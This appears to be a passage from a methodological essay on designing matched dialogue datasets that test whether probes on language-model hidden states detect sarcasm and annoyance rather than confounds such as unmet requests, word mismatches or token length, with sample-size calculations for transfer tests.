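The arrangement of the words still reveals whether the user's request was met, as well as the tone. The request is unmet in both sarcastic dialogues and met in both sincere ones, so a probe could tell them apart by detecting the failed request instead of sarcasm.

The probe might even detect only that the requested and reported outcomes are different words. This is an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a small artificial network, cites an observation by Marks (2024) that such combinations can commonly be read from models with a linear rule. The probe could therefore score perfectly on the four dialogues by detecting a word mismatch unrelated to the user's attitude.

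Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-H2A*, ran a published test with the same weakness. They wanted to drive a robot's face directly from a language model's hidden states. To check that their measure responded to context, they built 200 triplets from a sarcasm dataset:

| Version | Context | Quoted remark |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | Bad | Positive |
| Sincere | Good | The same positive words |
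| Literal complaint | Bad | Negative |

Each text received a valence score from −1 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant). In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, the sarcastic version scored 0.19 lower on average than the sincere one, although the quotations were identical. At the main positive word in the quotation, such as "well", the gap was 0.22. Llama-3.2-3B gave similar results.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the measure reflects the situation as well as the words, and the results support this. But the scores for sarcastic remarks and literal complaints largely overlapped, with 81.5% of the pairs less than 0.15 apart. The two versions in each pair share a bad context and differ in whether the speaker is sarcastic. The measure may therefore respond to the bad event but only slightly to sarcasm.

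To separate sarcasm from an unmet request, the dataset needs dialogues in which the shop ignores the request but the user is still pleased, and others in which the shop complies but the user is not pleased. Suppose the user needs a blue lamp and worries about having ordered the wrong one. The assistant reports that the shop kept the order and that the lamp is either "blue, not green" or "green, not blue". The user again replies "Great, thank you," which is sarcastic only if the lamp is green.

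| User asks for the order to be | Order | Lamp | Request met? | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Blue | Yes | Sincere |
| Kept | Kept | Green | Yes | Sarcastic |
| Cancelled | Kept | Blue | No | Sincere |
| Cancelled | Kept | Green | No | Sarcastic |

Swapping the colours, so that the user needs a green lamp, gives four more dialogues and makes each colour equally common in both classes. The dialogues in the first two rows contain exactly the same words in a different order, as do those in the last two. A probe trained on the original four dialogues should give high scores to the second and fourth rows if it detects sarcasm, and to the third and fourth if it detects unmet requests.

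The third row also helps control for surprise, since the user gets an unexpected outcome but their thanks are sincere. *Neural activity during processing Chinese irony text*, an experiment on brain responses to irony, included a similar control. Each of its 40 remarks appeared in three contexts: one that made it ironic, one that made it literal and predictable, and one that made it literal and unpredictable. Without the last context, an apparent response to irony could have been a response to anything unexpected.

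### When the outcome is disappointing

These extra dialogues still leave a confound, because every sarcastic ending follows a disappointing outcome. Varying the last line as well as the outcome breaks that link:

| User's last words | The lamp is the right colour | The lamp is the wrong colour |
|---|---|---|
| "Great, thank you." | Sincere thanks | Sarcasm |
| "Oh, how terrible." | A joke | A literal complaint |

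A probe for disappointment would give high scores to the right-hand column, and a probe for negative words would give high scores to the bottom row. Only a probe for irony would pick out the sarcasm and the joke.

The joke is a case of ironic praise, in which someone says something negative and means something positive. It may be hard to write convincingly. According to *Children's Processing of Written Ironic Praise and Ironic Criticism*, research has consistently found that people understand ironic criticism more easily than ironic praise. The two kinds could also differ in how badly the remark fits its context. To check this, *Context and working memory capacity affect the processing of written irony* had people rate the mismatch from 1 to 5. The averages were close, at 4.28 for ironic criticism and 4.18 for ironic praise.

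Irony is different from tone, though. The sarcastic user and the complaining user are both annoyed with the assistant, while the joking user is friendly. To detect annoyance, a researcher needs to compare annoyed users with users who get an equally bad outcome but aren't annoyed. For example, the user might first explain that choosing the wrong colour was their own fault and that they would be grateful for a quick check. When the lamp turns out to be green, "Great, thank you" may well be sincere thanks for checking. The explanation adds words, so it should also appear in dialogues with an annoyed user, such as one the assistant has kept waiting for an hour.

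Another control is to include dialogues with meaningless endings. *Irony and Proverb Comprehension in Schizophrenia* used 56 short German stories. In one, Petra hates fish, her mother cooks salmon, and Petra says, "Oh brilliant, my favourite meal!" In the literal counterpart, Katja, who loves spaghetti and gets plenty of it, makes the same remark. In a third kind of story, the closing remark is meaningless. If a sarcasm probe also gives meaningless endings high scores, it may only be detecting that the last line doesn't fit.

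### How other turns give the answer away

Words in one turn of a conversation can reveal the label of another, most obviously when the assistant apologizes. If it answers a sarcastic user with "I'm so sorry about the mix-up", a probe that covers the whole conversation can detect the sarcasm from the word "sorry" alone. The assistant's earlier report can cause the same problem if it contains "unfortunately" only when something has gone wrong.

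It isn't certain how often real assistants leak tone in this way. Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, put 52 questions to GPT-4 in three tones and reports that 34.6% of replies to negative prompts were positive, compared with 15.4% for neutral prompts. This is weak evidence because GPT-4 rated its own replies, and the ratings measured whether a reply took an affirmative position on the question rather than its tone. The text also gives a count of 14 negative replies to negative prompts, while the percentage in the table implies six.

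On instruction-following tasks, Luo and colleagues counted replies that contained phrases such as "sorry", "I understand" and "take a breath". Neither a frustrated voice nor frustrated wording detectably changed the style of any model's replies. However, the speakers were only mildly impatient and the models had nothing to apologise for, so complaints about orders might well produce more apologies.

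The safest solution is to end each dialogue with the user's last turn and take the hidden state at its final full stop. In Claude, the hidden state at the colon before the assistant's reply mostly reflected the tone of the coming reply, so a probe there could pick up an apology that the model hasn't written yet. If the dataset needs assistant turns, the researcher can use a phrase list like the one from Luo and colleagues to check whether apologies are more common in one class.

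Customers often become angrier as a conversation goes on, so a probe can score well by detecting how far into the conversation a message comes. In the order dialogues, the ending is always the third turn. For longer conversations, *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) offers a precedent. It analyses each turn separately, with 600 examples at every turn so that later turns don't have smaller samples. A tone dataset should also have equal numbers of each tone at every turn.

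Speaker labels such as "Customer" and "Agent" can't reveal the tone in the order dialogues, because the same user speaks the last line in every version. A researcher who also wants to study annoyed assistants should write a full set with the roles reversed and analyse it separately, because Claude represented the current speaker's emotion along a different direction from the other speaker's.

**Punctuation.** Writers often put quotation marks around a word they don't mean, and a probe can learn to detect those marks. In *Don’t Get Me Wrong*, another brain-response study, 120 remarks such as "That's fantastic" followed either a pleasant event or a slightly disappointing one. Half had quotation marks around the key word, but these included both literal and ironic remarks, so the marks didn't reveal whether a remark was ironic. The order dialogues can use the same comma and full stop throughout,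 which matters especially because the probe reads the hidden state of the full stop.

**Length in tokens.** Dialogues with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. Suppose a model splits "cancelled" into two tokens but keeps "kept" as one. In the original four dialogues, these words take up four or two tokens when the ending is sincere, and three when it is sarcastic. The average is three for both classes, so comparing averages would miss the difference, but a classifier that treats each length as a separate category would separate the classes perfectly. The "cancelled, not kept" wording removes the problem by giving the sincere and sarcastic versions of each request the same tokens. Models split words differently, so the researcher should check the lengths for every model.

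A language model can write hundreds of scenarios quickly, but it writes them in its own style. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) found that language models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's emails varied more. When the models rewrote people's emails, they made them more formal and empathetic, and the emails furthest from that style changed most. A generated rude message may therefore be less rude than intended. If people wrote the annoyed messages and a model wrote the calm ones, a probe could also separate them by author.

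It is safer to ask the model only for the scenario and its two outcomes, such as a window left open or closed, and insert these into fixed sentences. If the model instead writes a whole dialogue with a "sarcastic user", it will probably make the assistant more careless so that the user has something to be sarcastic about.

### Whether two versions have the same content

Fixed sentences leave little doubt about content but are too uniform to test tone fully, so the dataset also needs freer rewordings. Someone must then judge whether "Have a replacement here by Friday" makes the same request as "Please send a replacement by Friday." Research on paraphrases in conversation suggests that people will often disagree on such judgments.

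Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, studied news interviews in which the host may restate what the guest has just said. They count two passages as a context-dependent paraphrase if they mean roughly the same thing in that situation, even if they wouldn't elsewhere. "I know they are cruel" and "You know they are cruel" qualify, because "I" and "you" refer to the same person when the speaker changes.

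ContextDeP has 5,581 annotations of 600 pairs of utterances. Prospective annotators first took a 15-minute training with examples and exercises. Of those who finished it, 49% passed, and only they contributed to the dataset. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Set | Pairs | Paraphrases by majority vote | Average match with the other annotators' majority | Alpha |
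|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 100 | 54 | 71% | 0.32 |
| Random | 100 | 13 | 72% | 0.23 |
| Chosen as likely paraphrases | 400 | 254 | 65% | 0.19 |

These figures are low for people who had passed a test on the task. The researchers inspected 100 annotations and found 90% at least plausible, so in their judgement carelessness explains only a little of the disagreement. In one pair, the guest says, "Maybe the money will help," and the host replies, "It can't hurt, let's put it that way." Nine of 20 annotators called this a paraphrase. The host may be agreeing that the money will help or suggesting that it won't do much.

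Other pairs are difficult because the listener has to fill something in. When a guest says that his wife "is going through the same thing", the host's "She's also looking for work" is a paraphrase only for someone who knows what "the same thing" refers to. Annotators also have to decide when a restatement has become a new conclusion. In one example, a guest says that people outside the country have no constitutional protections, and the host replies, "So, you don't have a problem with Facebook giving the government access" to the accounts of people applying to enter. The reply sounds like a summary, but it applies the guest's claim to Facebook, which the guest had not mentioned.

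Comparing two versions of the same customer's message should be easier than this, because the speaker doesn't change and annotators don't have to find the relevant part of a long answer. But the same disputes can arise. "Have a replacement here by Friday" might mean the lamp must arrive by Friday, while "Please send a replacement by Friday" might only mean the shop must post it by then.

Narrow questions should work better than asking whether two messages "mean the same". Raters can say what the user wants, by when, and what the user will do if they don't get it. The researcher then compares the answers for the two versions. This comparison would also have exposed a flaw in the prompts from Bardol, whose two versions differ in belief as well as tone. The positive version calls it "obvious" that coffee improves concentration, and the negative version calls it "dubious".

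Wegmann and colleagues also used annotators' time efficiently. Outside the balanced set, they collected at least three annotations for every pair and up to 15 for pairs with strong disagreement. A tone dataset could do the same and publish the share of votes for each item, so that other researchers can see whether a probe fails on clear cases or only on disputed ones. A language model is a poor substitute for annotators on the disputed cases. People disagreed more about the pairs that GPT-4, the best classifier tested, got wrong than about those it got right.

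### The checks, in order

**Blind human ratings** come first, because later results mean little if readers don't hear the intended tone. In the order dialogues, "Great, thank you" after a failed request could be sarcastic, resigned or inattentive. Raters should not know the intended label, and each should see only one version of a scenario, since comparing versions would reveal what the researcher changed. One group can rate tone and another answer the questions about content. *Irony Processing in Adults with ADHD* used 24 pairs of stories after such checks had confirmed that readers took the key phrase as intended and found both versions equally natural. If one version fails, the researcher should drop or rewrite the whole set of matched dialogues, because removing only that version would upset the balance of words.

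The next step is to train **word-only and length-only baselines**. For the fixed sentences, the researcher can train these on the complete dataset. If a linear classifier on plain counts gets an AUROC above 0.5 on its own training data, the construction contains a mistake. For freer rewordings, a baseline can memorise individual texts, so it needs to be tested on held-out examples. The baselines should include word pairs and word presence as well as counts. The researcher can reasonably add a check against emotion lexicons, but it would not have detected a clue like "cancelled" and "kept" appearing together.

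**Splitting by scenario** puts all versions of the lamp order in the training set or all of them in the test set. With balanced dialogues, an ordinary random split can teach the word counter the wrong pattern. If "kept, kept" is in the test set and the other three original dialogues are in the training set, the word counter is trained on "cancelled, cancelled" as sincere and the two mixed dialogues as sarcastic. It learns that more uses of "kept" mean sarcasm, and wrongly labels the test dialogue sarcastic with high confidence. A baseline far below chance is therefore a sign that matched dialogues have been separated.

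*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* goes further when it tests word-frequency probes. Its training and test sets share none of the words or word sequences being tested, so memorising them can't help the probe. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) tests for memorisation by giving words random labels, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do. A tone researcher could do the same with closing remarks, giving "Great, thank you" one arbitrary label and "Perfect, thanks" another. If the probe learns these labels as easily as it learns tone, it has enough capacity to memorise the remarks.

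**Transfer to unseen wording** is the last and hardest check. Researchers could test a probe trained on "Great, thank you" first on new scenarios that end with "Perfect, just what I asked for," then on sarcasm through exaggeration ("Truly the finest service of my life") and annoyance through cold formality ("I note that my instructions were not followed"). New ratings must confirm the tone of these dialogues, and the test should include neutral paraphrases of the same turns. A further test could use real messages in both tones from the same conversations, which would give less control over wording but avoid patterns introduced by the generator.

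Marks's observation is also a reason to vary the training dialogues. *Compressed Computation* summarises the argument that if a second feature stays constant during training, a probe may learn the combination of that feature with the target. The probe would then give the right answers in training and the opposite ones when the second feature changes. For example, a probe trained only on dialogues about shopping may reverse its answers on dialogues about medical appointments.

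This risk was smaller in the paper's toy network than one would expect from the argument. The listed weights for reading out the combination are about 2.4 times as large overall as those for the simple feature, so the usual penalty on large weights would favour the simple feature. The same penalty could hurt a probe on the original four dialogues, where the label is a combination of two features. If the probe fails there, the researcher should try a weaker penalty before concluding that the model doesn't represent the difference.

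### How many pairs are enough

The clearest way to score the transfer test is to compare matched dialogues. For each scenario, the researcher compares a sarcastic and a sincere version of the same request and counts a success if the sarcastic one scores higher. Guessing succeeds 50% of the time. New wording may raise or lower all the scores together without changing which of the two is higher.

A modest but real ability might give 60%. The number of independent pairs needed to distinguish a success rate $p_1$ from a chance rate $p_0$ is approximately:

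$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. With $p_0 = 0.5$ and $p_1 = 0.6$:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times 0.49}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

The number depends heavily on how far the probe is from chance:

| True success rate | Independent pairs needed |
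|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

An exact test is slightly stricter than this approximation, so a few more pairs would be sensible. With 24 pairs, the number of stories in the ADHD study, a probe would need a success rate well above 70% for a reliable result. That study could use so few stories because many people read each one. A probe always gives the same text the same score, so rerunning it adds no information.

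The pairs must also be independent, but pairs from the same scenario usually aren't. If each scenario supplies $m$ pairs whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the researcher needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many pairs. With two pairs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the researcher needs 291 pairs from 146 scenarios, instead of 194 independent pairs. Writing one pair for each of 194 scenarios requires inventing more scenarios but writing fewer dialogues, and it tests the probe on a wider range of situations.
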